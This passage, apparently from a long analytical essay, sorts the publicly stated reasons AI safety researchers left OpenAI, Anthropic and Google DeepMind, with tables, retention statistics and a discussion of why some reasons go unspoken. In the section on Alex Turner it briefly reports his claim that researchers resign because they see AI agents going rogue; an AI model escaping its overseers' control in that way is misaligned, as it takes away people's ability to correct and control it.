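Leaving in both cases could also mean that Dana needed both a fair hearing and a delayed launch to stay. But someone with such a specific grievance would normally mention the launch, so a statement that names no decision is more likely to be about the company's overall direction.

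Some reasons have little to do with procedure, outcome or strategy, so the sorting needs three more categories:

- **Resources for safety work:** the company gave safety researchers too little computing power, staff or time.
- **Freedom to publish:** the company restricted what researchers could write or say in public.
- **Personal or no stated complaint:** the person wanted a different job or life, or gave no criticism of the employer.

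Strategy disagreements can also be with one company or with the whole industry. A researcher who distrusts OpenAI may be happy at Anthropic, but changing labs won't resolve the objection of someone who thinks nobody should be building these systems.

Departing researchers rarely answer the two questions outright, so a reader has to infer the answers. The remedy a researcher proposes and the job they take next are useful clues. For example, someone who goes straight to a competitor probably doesn't object to frontier models as such. Here a reason counts as stated if the person gave it as a ground for leaving or as a complaint about the employer in a resignation statement, and as inferred if it depends on interpretation. One person can have several reasons.

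### Jan Leike and the missing computing power

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team. The company set it up in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured as of that July. Leike resigned in May 2024 and explained why in a series of posts on X on 17 May.

He gave several reasons. He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about strategy, specifically the company's "core priorities". He also complained about resources, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He said the research was getting harder to do, which might have been another result of the compute shortage or might refer to obstacles he did not describe. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

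Journalists usually shorten that last remark. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* and the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) both report Leike as saying that safety had taken a back seat. Leaving out the words "culture and processes" makes him seem to be complaining only about priorities. The full sentence is partly a complaint about process, though a vague one, since he did not say which process OpenAI had neglected.

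Leike did not mention GPT-4o when he explained why he left, although he left within days of its launch and some staff thought its testing was rushed. He did hint at a decision about how to divide the company's computing power, so the two questions have to be asked about that decision instead.

Leike seems to have left mainly over strategy, and the chip shortage was how that disagreement affected his daily work. He would probably have left even if a committee he considered fair had heard his case before refusing the chips, because his research would still have stalled. If the executives had kept the same procedure but given him all the chips he wanted, he would have had more reason to stay. But he also wanted the company to put much more effort into security, monitoring and preparing for the effects of AI on society, and extra chips for his own team would not have achieved that.

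Fortune reported later that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything near 20% and that leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. The promise covered four years, and OpenAI did not say how much the team would get in any one of them, so leaders could have believed they still had time to keep it. But if executives can quietly set aside a public promise, a researcher who planned his work around it has a grievance about procedure as well as resources, though Leike did not make the complaint about procedure himself.

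Sam Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it, but he did not address Leike's complaint about computing power. OpenAI closed the team the same week and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Less than two weeks later, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic to continue the work, which suggests that he objected to OpenAI rather than to building frontier models.

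### Complaints about procedure

The clearest process complaint came from Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who gave notice at OpenAI on 14 May 2024, hours before she heard that Sutskever and Leike were leaving. She wrote that the company needed to improve basic things, beginning with "decision-making processes; accountability; transparency; documentation; policy enforcement", all of which a lab could act on without changing its launch dates.

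It is less certain that those changes would have kept her. She also wanted OpenAI to do more about AI's effects on inequality, rights and the environment, and said she shared Leike's and Sutskever's concerns, so she probably disagreed with the company's strategy too.

When David Robinson left OpenAI's safety team in October 2026, he spoke of a lack of care at the company and recommended safeguards like those in the nuclear industry. His reason for leaving could be classed as process, strategy or both. The remark about care is ambiguous, and the safeguards are largely procedural, though a company that adopted them in full would have to launch less often. Robinson may have seen a fair procedure and a slower company as much the same thing.

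### Losing confidence in the company

Other researchers left because they did not trust OpenAI to make good decisions in future. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, wrote that he quit in April 2024 after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. William Saunders, a member of the Superalignment team, resigned in February 2024. He thought OpenAI's leaders were putting new products first. He later said he had asked himself whether the company was more like the Apollo programme or the *Titanic*, and had not wanted to end up working for "the Titanic of AI".

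Both men disagreed over strategy rather than a single launch, but their worry was partly about who would make the most important decisions. Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. A better hearing for staff would not have met that objection, because executives would still have decided, but giving an outside body the power to stop the company might have. Someone designing a release procedure should therefore allow for the possibility that people who leave over strategy want a much stronger procedure than the lab is offering.

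The founders of Anthropic had left OpenAI over strategy several years earlier. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020, and a group of colleagues followed, some of whom worked on safety and others on building models. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied the common assumption that they had objected to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft or to its plans to sell its technology. He said it was "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision", and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

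If that is right, neither a fairer procedure nor a different decision on the Microsoft deal would have kept them. Amodei was speaking four years later, as the head of a competitor, and had reason to describe the split as a difference in vision rather than a quarrel. However, Anthropic's founders went on to build and sell frontier models with money from Amazon and Google, which is hard to reconcile with an objection to commerce as such.

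Shaya Zarkesh resigned from Anthropic partly from doubt that the world was "better off because Anthropic existed", according to *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), written about three months later. Zarkesh was not a safety researcher, but had joined in October 2024, done research on reinforcement learning and later led an internal infrastructure team.

In the letter, Zarkesh accepted that Anthropic's leaders were sincere and that the company tended to hire altruistic people. But Zarkesh argued that employees who believe their company is the most responsible have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can more easily justify compromising on safety to do so. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. It then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing forward as desirable.

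Asking either of the two questions would not identify a decision to blame here, because each step looked reasonable to people who had accepted the previous one. Zarkesh also described growing more convinced after leaving, through hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. The November letter is therefore better evidence of what Zarkesh believed by then than of what was decisive in August.

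### Jacob Coxon and the race

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic drew more attention than any before it, was not a safety researcher either. He had worked for about three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he told Axios he had spent four months at Anthropic, but paddo also gives a start date in July, which would make it about two.

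On 8 September 2026, he published seven posts on X. In the first, he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and can make itself more capable. In an interview the next day, Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared it could happen in future. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said, or "skip steps in the oversight process".

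The two statements are consistent if the irresponsible act is the race itself. Coxon expected competition to cause process failures, such as skipped reviews, but he reported none at Anthropic so far.

His departure is the plainest case of a disagreement with the industry's strategy. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and had found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of the interview. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry agreed to slow down. This suggests that neither a fairer review at Anthropic nor the cancellation of one model would have changed that conclusion.

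His posts support this reading. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". paddo also quotes him as saying that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and that a private company should not start the final phase of AI development from its own Slack workspace.

*AISN #81*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, describes Coxon as resigning over concerns that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). That is accurate, but the concern alone does not explain his departure, because three Anthropic researchers who shared it stayed. Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead who publicly agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve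 alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one, as Stanciuc reports. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo. The three differed from Coxon on whether working at a careful lab made the outcome better.

Amodei addressed the same point in his reply. Mint's *'World has to work together...'* reports that he told CNN he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and said Coxon had been criticising the industry's speed rather than Anthropic. That is partly right, since Coxon did think better of Anthropic than of its competitors, but he had called both his employers irresponsible.

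They also disagreed about the remedy. Coxon wanted to consider a ban, while Amodei wanted labs to pace their work without halting training. He warned that if careful developers went too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology". paddo concludes that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing with Coxon. That was a fair judgement in mid-September, but Anthropic later made a sacrifice by delaying its next training run.

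Neither company immediately replied to the Associated Press, whose report MPR News published as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The report notes that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Coxon objected that no company could reliably keep such a promise while racing.

By November, he was less sure of his choice. At a Stanford event, he said he was not convinced that he was having more impact outside than he would have had "by staying and doing safety research", and that he might go back, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He still criticised the labs, accusing them of giving "lip service" to slowing down so that their employees would not leave in large numbers. The two questions do not cover his case, because what might have kept him was a different job at the same company,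 rather than a different procedure or decision.

Steven Adler's departure looks similar, but his reason has to be inferred. Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, left in November 2024 and announced it the following January. He wrote that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" and called the race to AGI a very risky gamble. He argued that even a lab that wanted to be responsible could face competitors who cut corners to catch up. These are objections to the industry, but he did not say they were why he left.

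### Objections to one decision

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind in July 2026 over Google's agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. Turner said the deal lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The deal was a release decision, though of a different kind from a product launch, because it settled who would get the company's models and with what safeguards.

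Before leaving, Turner organised a petition signed by more than 250 employees and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative, NDTV reported. His case is unusually easy to sort because he had argued in detail, so he did not lack voice, and had written down the decision he would have accepted. He would probably have stayed if the same leaders had adopted his limits. A more courteous rejection would hardly have helped, since he wrote that he "couldn't stay at Google in good conscience". He seems to have had what Skitka calls a moral mandate.

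Google replied that it still opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner answered that these commitments were not binding. They may have largely agreed on what the Pentagon should not do with the models but disagreed on whether a non-binding commitment was enough.

In later interviews, Turner also said that OpenAI and Anthropic should slow down and that researchers were resigning because they could see AI agents going rogue. He may well have held these views about the industry in July, but he did not give them as his reason for leaving. A reporter who asks a former employee about AI in general can easily make an objection to one contract look like a warning about AI in general.

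Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over advertising in February 2026, on the day the company began testing ads in ChatGPT. She was an economist, not mainly a safety researcher, and had spent two years there studying how the company built and priced its models, with some early work on safety policy. In a New York Times essay that week, she wrote that people had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and that a business built on advertising would be tempted to exploit that information.

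She had "deep reservations" about OpenAI's strategy, though she did not think advertising was wrong in itself, and she felt the company had stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. She proposed alternatives, including an independent oversight body with real authority over how the company used people's data. If OpenAI had set up such a body before it introduced advertisements, she might have accepted them. Her reasons therefore fall under outcome and strategy, and perhaps process.

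OpenAI said it would label advertisements clearly, keep conversations private from advertisers, and not let advertising influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected the first version of the ads to follow those principles but doubted that later ones would.

### Publishing, and the closing of teams

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, left in October 2024 largely to write more freely. The company had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important. He thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits on publishing, but OpenAI's had become too tight for him. He also wanted more time for his own research, and he wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased, when he commented on policy.

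Brundage added that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. He did not give this as his reason for leaving, and he wrote that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute it, though newspapers widely quoted the remark as a parting accusation. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry.

Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI and not a safety researcher, made a sharper complaint than Brundage's when he left in 2025. In an internal message, he accused the company of turning his research team into a propaganda arm and discouraging work on AI's negative effects, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. Brundage could have carried on under a lighter review, but Cunningham's complaint would need a different remedy, because a researcher who thinks his employer wants only favourable results will distrust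 any review it runs.

When Brundage left, OpenAI closed his AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for more powerful AI, and moved some of its members elsewhere. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him, left at the end of November 2024. She wrote that with Brundage gone and the team dissolved, she could pursue OpenAI's mission better from outside. She had also been "unsettled by some of the shifts" of the past year and the loss of so many colleagues. Her complaint was about the company's direction and, at least by implication, about resources, because OpenAI had closed the team she worked in.

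OpenAI closed a third team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. The team had about half a dozen people, who explained and promoted the company's aim of making AGI benefit everyone. The company described the change as routine reorganisation and gave the members other work. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team, became OpenAI's chief futurist. He is not in the table because he did not resign from the company.

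The leaders of Superalignment and AGI Readiness had already decided to leave before their teams were closed, so the closures do not explain their departures. A company may reasonably reorganise a small team after its leader leaves, but the effect on the remaining staff can be the same as if the company had meant to end their work. Campbell's resignation followed from both Brundage's departure and the closure of AGI Readiness.

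### Personal reasons and unclear ones

Some researchers said explicitly that they had no complaint. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who took over its alignment research after Leike, moved to Anthropic in August 2024. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He also said that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in the field, and that his decision was "a personal one".

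Sutskever voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that he was confident it would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence, which he said would protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. His departure statement expresses no disagreement with OpenAI, though the vote and the new company may lead readers to suspect one. This section sorts by stated reasons because sorting by suspected ones would let the sorter choose the result.

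Mrinank Sharma's letter of February 2026 is the hardest to classify by reason. He had worked at Anthropic since 2023, where his work included sycophancy and defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and had led its Safeguards Research Team since it formed in early 2025. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from "a whole series of interconnected crises", not only from AI. PC Gamer's unsympathetic article, *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*, reports that he planned to move back to Britain and perhaps take a degree in poetry.

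One passage sounds like criticism of Anthropic: Sharma wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". PC Gamer took this as a hint that the company might be abandoning its principles to compete. But Sharma said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society at large, and he named no decision, manager or rule. Neither of the two questions can be answered from the letter. His stated reasons are personal, though a disagreement about strategy may be behind them.

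### People whom OpenAI dismissed

The two questions are about whether someone would have stayed, so they don't apply to people who had no choice. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024 and accused him of leaking information. He said the supposed leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive.

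Aschenbrenner said his serious trouble at OpenAI began when he wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models, and shared it with members of the board. He said the company formally warned him for this and later told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. If Aschenbrenner is right, this would be the most serious of the process complaints, because he lost his job partly for taking a security concern to the directors.

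A similar dispute followed when OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in October 2026. According to Wiblin, the company told them in separate meetings at the same hour and, by their account, gave each a different and rather weak reason. It later cited a larger breach of trust but did not say exactly what had happened. The Wall Street Journal traced the firings to an investigation of leaks. The researchers' complaints do not show why they were fired, and neither does that of Ryan Beiermeister, who also lost her job at OpenAI in 2026.

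### The departures in one table

The table covers people who chose to leave and whose reasons are public. Anthropic's founders are one entry because they left as a group, and policy researchers who worked on AI risk count as safety staff. "Company" and "industry" show whether a strategy disagreement was with the company or the industry. The author sorted the reasons, and another reader could reasonably put several of the inferred ones in different categories.

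| Person | Left | Role | Category | Supporting words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | OpenAI, 2020–21 | Research and policy leaders, some in safety | Strategy (company) | "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision" |
| William Saunders | OpenAI, February 2024 | Superalignment researcher | Strategy (company) | "the Titanic of AI" |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Governance researcher | Strategy (company) | "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly" |
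| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-leader of Superalignment | No stated complaint | "both safe and beneficial" |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-leader of Superalignment | Strategy (company); resources; process | "core priorities"; "struggling for compute"; "safety culture and processes" |
| Gretchen Krueger | OpenAI, May 2024 | Policy researcher | Process; strategy (company, inferred) | "decision-making processes; accountability; transparency" |
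| John Schulman | OpenAI, August 2024 | Co-founder, led alignment research | Personal | "my decision is a personal one" |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Adviser on AGI readiness | Freedom to publish; personal | Found it hard to publish on all the topics he thought important |
| Rosie Campbell | OpenAI, November 2024 | Policy researcher | Strategy (company, inferred); resources (inferred) | "unsettled by some of the shifts" |
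| Steven Adler | OpenAI, November 2024 | Safety researcher | Strategy (industry, inferred) | "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" |
| Tom Cunningham | OpenAI, 2025 | Economist, not safety staff | Freedom to publish | Accused OpenAI of discouraging critical research |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Leader of safeguards research | Personal; strategy (company, inferred) | "pressures to set aside what matters most" |
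| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Economist, not mainly safety staff | Outcome; strategy (company); process (inferred) | "deep reservations" about OpenAI's strategy |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind, July 2026 | Alignment researcher | Outcome | "couldn't stay at Google in good conscience" |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic, about August 2026 | Research infrastructure, not safety staff | Strategy (company) | Doubted that the world was "better off because Anthropic existed" |
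| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher, not safety staff | Strategy (industry) | "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, October 2026 | Led transparency work on the safety team | Process (inferred); strategy (company, inferred) | "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" |

The 17 entries contain 26 reasons:

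| Category | Stated | Inferred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy disagreement | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Process complaint | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Personal or no stated complaint | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Outcome disagreement | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Resources for safety work | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Freedom to publish | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Strategy is the most common reason, even without the inferred reasons. It is also the most common among the 13 people who were safety staff, applying to nine of them. Everyone who complained about process also seems to have had a wider disagreement. Only Turner and Hitzig left over a specific decision they named, Turner over a military contract and Hitzig over advertising. None of the 17 said they left because executives had released a particular model against its testers' advice.

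## How much the departures prove

The 17 departures sorted above are only the ones whose reasons became public. Judging how typical they are would require knowing how many safety staff each lab had, how many left, and whether other technical staff left at the same rate. The labs don't publish these numbers, and outsiders' estimates are rough.

### How many safety staff there are

The leading labs declined to tell the columnist Parmy Olson how many safety staff they employed, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to count them. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of her March 2026 column, reports that Glass.ai found 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of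 the 373.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low but gave no figures. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams, which is a fair objection to any count by job title. Glass.ai used a broad definition that included temporary fellows and people who protect users' mental health. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) covered only technical work and counted 604 full-time staff in the whole field, including nonprofits.

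An exact count of safety staff for one month would not be enough either, because the public departures are spread over six years. Nobody outside the labs knows how many safety staff worked there in total over that time.

### Kokotajlo's estimate for OpenAI

The best-known estimate of how many left is Daniel Kokotajlo's. He told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained, a loss of about 14 people, or nearly half, during 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) names ten of those who had left. OpenAI praised its safety record in response but, as quoted, gave no figures.

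Kokotajlo knew the group well but had left in April, so he was counting the later departures from outside. The share who left also depends on whom he included. If he overlooked ten people who stayed, it falls to 35%.

OpenAI's company-wide retention rate gives some idea of how many departures would have been normal. According to SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025), 67% of the people OpenAI hired were still there two years later. At a steady rate, about 18% would leave each year, so a group of 30 would lose five or six. Losing 14 in under a year is far more than that, and a modest error in Kokotajlo's count would not explain the difference.

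The estimate is therefore decent evidence that safety researchers were leaving OpenAI unusually fast in 2024, but much weaker evidence of why they left. The group's two best-known leaders resigned in May and OpenAI closed their team, which could have led others to leave whatever they thought of the company's decisions. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" and suspected that most shared his view that OpenAI was not ready for AGI, but he couldn't speak for all of them.

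A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* advised OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity". Without staff numbers, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has done so.

### Retention at the labs

Two firms have published more recent comparisons of the labs, though neither separates safety staff from their colleagues.

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki Data) |
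|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, took its figures from self-written LinkedIn profiles. The figures cover all employees, including sales and office staff. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, repeated them in 2026, which may make them look more recent and better confirmed than they are. Contracts can also keep employees from leaving. Fortune (2025) reported that some labs impose strict noncompete agreements, which delay a move to a competitor.

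Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, presents Zeki's ratios as a sign of which companies are winning the competition for staff. The people Zeki tracked have more in common with safety researchers than the people in SignalFire's data do, but Zeki's ratios depend on company growth as much as on departures.

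Suppose two labs each start the year with 100 researchers and lose 20 of them. One doubles in size, so it hires 120 people, or six for each departure. The other grows by a fifth, so it hires 40, or two for each departure. Both lost staff at the same rate, but the ratio of hires to departures makes the first look three times as good at keeping them. Zeki estimates that OpenAI's staff in these jobs recently grew by about 97% a year and DeepMind's by 27%. Much of the difference between their ratios may therefore come from growth rather than retention.

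SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) gives a turnover rate of about 9% for engineers at 12 large technology companies. If that is an annual rate, about 83% would remain after two years, slightly more than at Anthropic or DeepMind. But the 12 companies have many long-serving engineers, who tend to leave less often than new hires, so the two labs may be as good or better at keeping staff.

### Why some reasons become public and others don't

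Former staff often have reasons to say less than they think. Before May 2024, OpenAI's exit terms meant that former employees who criticized the company could lose most of their equity, so the silence of people who left earlier is poor evidence that they were content. Some of the criticism that followed may reflect older grievances that people had become free to voice. Even without such terms, owning shares can discourage former employees from criticizing a company, because they lose money if an accusation lowers the share price.

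Confidentiality probably suppresses some complaints more than others. A researcher can call the AI race reckless without revealing a secret, but one who says that executives ignored a test report has to describe the report and may be sued for it. None of the 17 said they left because a lab released a model against its testers' advice, but a lawyer would tell them to leave out that kind of reason. Disagreements about strategy may be so common in public statements partly because they are the safest to publish.

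People who announce their reasons for leaving also differ from those who leave quietly, and may be more senior, have more savings, or feel more strongly. Of the ten people Goldman names, only Sutskever, Leike and Schulman are among the 17. She gives no individual reason for the other seven, who include well-regarded researchers from the same group.

Even a frank person may not know exactly why they left. Coxon described his decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" until "eventually it kind of snapped", according to The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Someone writing a statement a few days later has to turn months of unease into an argument, and the strongest argument may not be what made them leave.

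A researcher's next job can also affect the reasons they give for leaving. One who joins a competitor has a reason to find fault with the old employer, and one who joins a campaign group has a reason to stress the danger. Someone who hopes to do paid work for the labs may soften their criticism. A statement made before the new job is better evidence, but outsiders seldom know when the job talks began. Leike, for example, criticised OpenAI less than two weeks before announcing his move to Anthropic.

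Journalists then choose which departures to cover, and a warning about human extinction makes a better headline than a complaint about unread reports. When Nolan asked five current and former DeepMind staff why people were leaving, they mentioned large cash offers, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. Zeki's researchers suspected that stricter rules on publishing had also made the lab less attractive. None of these reasons is about safety, and someone who read only about the famous resignations would hardly know that people leave for them.

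### An invented example

Suppose that 20 safety researchers leave a lab, 8 over process and 12 over outcomes. A quarter of the first group and half of the second explain their reasons in public. The public then hears from 2 people who complain about process and 6 about outcomes, so process seems to account for 25% of the departures when the true share is 40%. If the two groups' speaking rates were swapped, the public accounts would overstate the share due to process.

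| | Left over process | Left over outcomes | Share over process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who left | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Those who speak, if outcome leavers speak more | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| Those who speak, if process leavers speak more | 4 | 3 | 57% |

Both counts would be correct, but a reader might conclude in the first case that better procedures would do little to keep staff, and in the second that the same lab's problem is mainly procedural.

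The size of the error depends only on how the two groups' speaking rates compare. The public ratio of process to outcome complaints equals the true ratio multiplied by the process group's speaking rate divided by the outcome group's. In the first case, the process group speaks at half the rate of the outcome group, so a true ratio of 8:12 becomes 1:3 in public.

Running the same calculation backwards on the real departures gives an estimate of how many of all leavers had a process complaint. Four of the 17 departures, or 24%, included one. If people with such complaints were half as likely to speak publicly as everyone else, the share among all leavers would be 38%. If they were twice as likely, it would be 13%. The confidentiality problem makes the higher figure somewhat more plausible, but nobody has measured the speaking rates, and they could quite possibly differ by more than two to one.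 Collecting more public statements would not help, because the new ones would be skewed in the same way.

### Moves between labs

A job move is harder to embellish than a statement, and it leaves a record even when the person says nothing. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Zeki later found that, of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

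Some people move to Anthropic because they trust it more on safety, but the moves don't show that this is the general reason. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) describes Anthropic as continuing to attract alignment researchers from OpenAI. SignalFire's figures, however, cover engineers in general, and the firm gives other explanations, including Anthropic's novelty, the independence it gives researchers, and the popularity of its product. Meta also drew nearly as many people from DeepMind as Anthropic did, and hardly anyone considers Meta the most cautious lab.

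Safety researchers also have few employers to choose from. By Glass.ai's count, Anthropic employs almost a third of the safety staff at the four labs, so many of those who change jobs would end up there even if they chose at random.

A better test would compare the moves of safety researchers with those of other engineers at the same lab. Suppose safety staff moved from OpenAI to Anthropic 20 times as often as in the other direction, while for other engineers the ratio was only 8 to 1. Concern about safety would then be a likely explanation for the difference. If the ratios were the same, pay and prospects might explain both. Neither firm has published this comparison.

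Joining a competitor suggests that someone doesn't object to the whole industry, but they may come to object later. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before deciding that no company could do the work responsibly.

### What those who stay say

After Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", and another wrote that he had taken "the group chat public". The New York Times spoke to a dozen employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, and six said AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all".

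Judging by these remarks, many of Coxon's colleagues apparently agreed with him but stayed in their jobs. This weakens a common reading of his departure, that he saw something they had missed or were afraid to say.

The people who stay are a selected group too. They may stay because they have unvested shares or believe they do more good inside the company. Those who talk to reporters are probably more worried than average. The "we" in the message referred to the members of a group chat, who may not be representative of the rest of the company.

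Signatures on open letters give slightly better numbers, but the counts depend heavily on each letter's wording. In October 2025, a statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it could be done safely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current Anthropic employees among its signatories, five from Google DeepMind and four from OpenAI. The following July, hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the milder letter on pacing. Staff may have grown more worried in those nine months, particularly after the Hugging Face attack. But the second letter asked for less, and the companies supported it, so signing it took less courage.

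Giving up a job or a fortune is good evidence that someone is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong about a risk. Among several hundred safety staff, a few would probably think their employer was reckless even if it made good decisions, so one resignation is weak evidence that a lab makes bad ones. A loss of staff like the one Kokotajlo described is stronger evidence, because it would be surprising at a lab whose safety researchers mostly trusted it.

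### Fairness and turnover in other workplaces

Research on ordinary workplaces can help estimate how many departures a fairer procedure might prevent. Employees who think their employer's procedures fair are generally less inclined to leave, but the link is often modest. Among 448 employees of an Australian local council, the correlation between perceived procedural fairness and wanting to leave was −0.27 for women and −0.11 for men. Perceived fairness thus accounted for about 7.5% of the variation in wanting to leave among the women and about 1% among the men.

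*Perceived organizational justice and turnover intention among hospital healthcare workers* reports a similar result from a survey of 179 hospital staff. They rated the fairness of their pay and other rewards (distributive fairness), their managers' procedures, the respect managers showed them, and the explanations managers gave. Together, the four ratings explained 9.9% of the variation in wanting to leave, beyond what age, gender, education and experience explained. Distributive fairness had the strongest link (a standardised coefficient of −0.23). The coefficient for managers' procedures was −0.07, too small to distinguish from chance.

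That last figure may understate the importance of procedure. Colquitt and colleagues' meta-analysis found that the kinds of fairness are moderately to highly related, since a manager who sets pay carelessly often explains it badly too. When measures overlap, a statistical model can attribute most of their shared effect to one of them. The surveys also measured whether people wanted to leave, and many who want to leave never do. Like the surveys of commitment and trust, they can't show which opinion came first.

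The reasons people give for leaving can also change over time. In the standard example, Zarandona and Camuso's *A Study of Exit Interviews* (1985), 38% of departing employees blamed pay and benefits and 4% blamed their supervisors. When they were asked again 18 months later, 12% blamed pay and 24% blamed supervisors. The most likely explanation is that they needed references when they left, and complaining about pay was safer than complaining about their supervisors. Safety researchers who cite personal reasons when they leave may likewise say more after they have sold their shares in the company.

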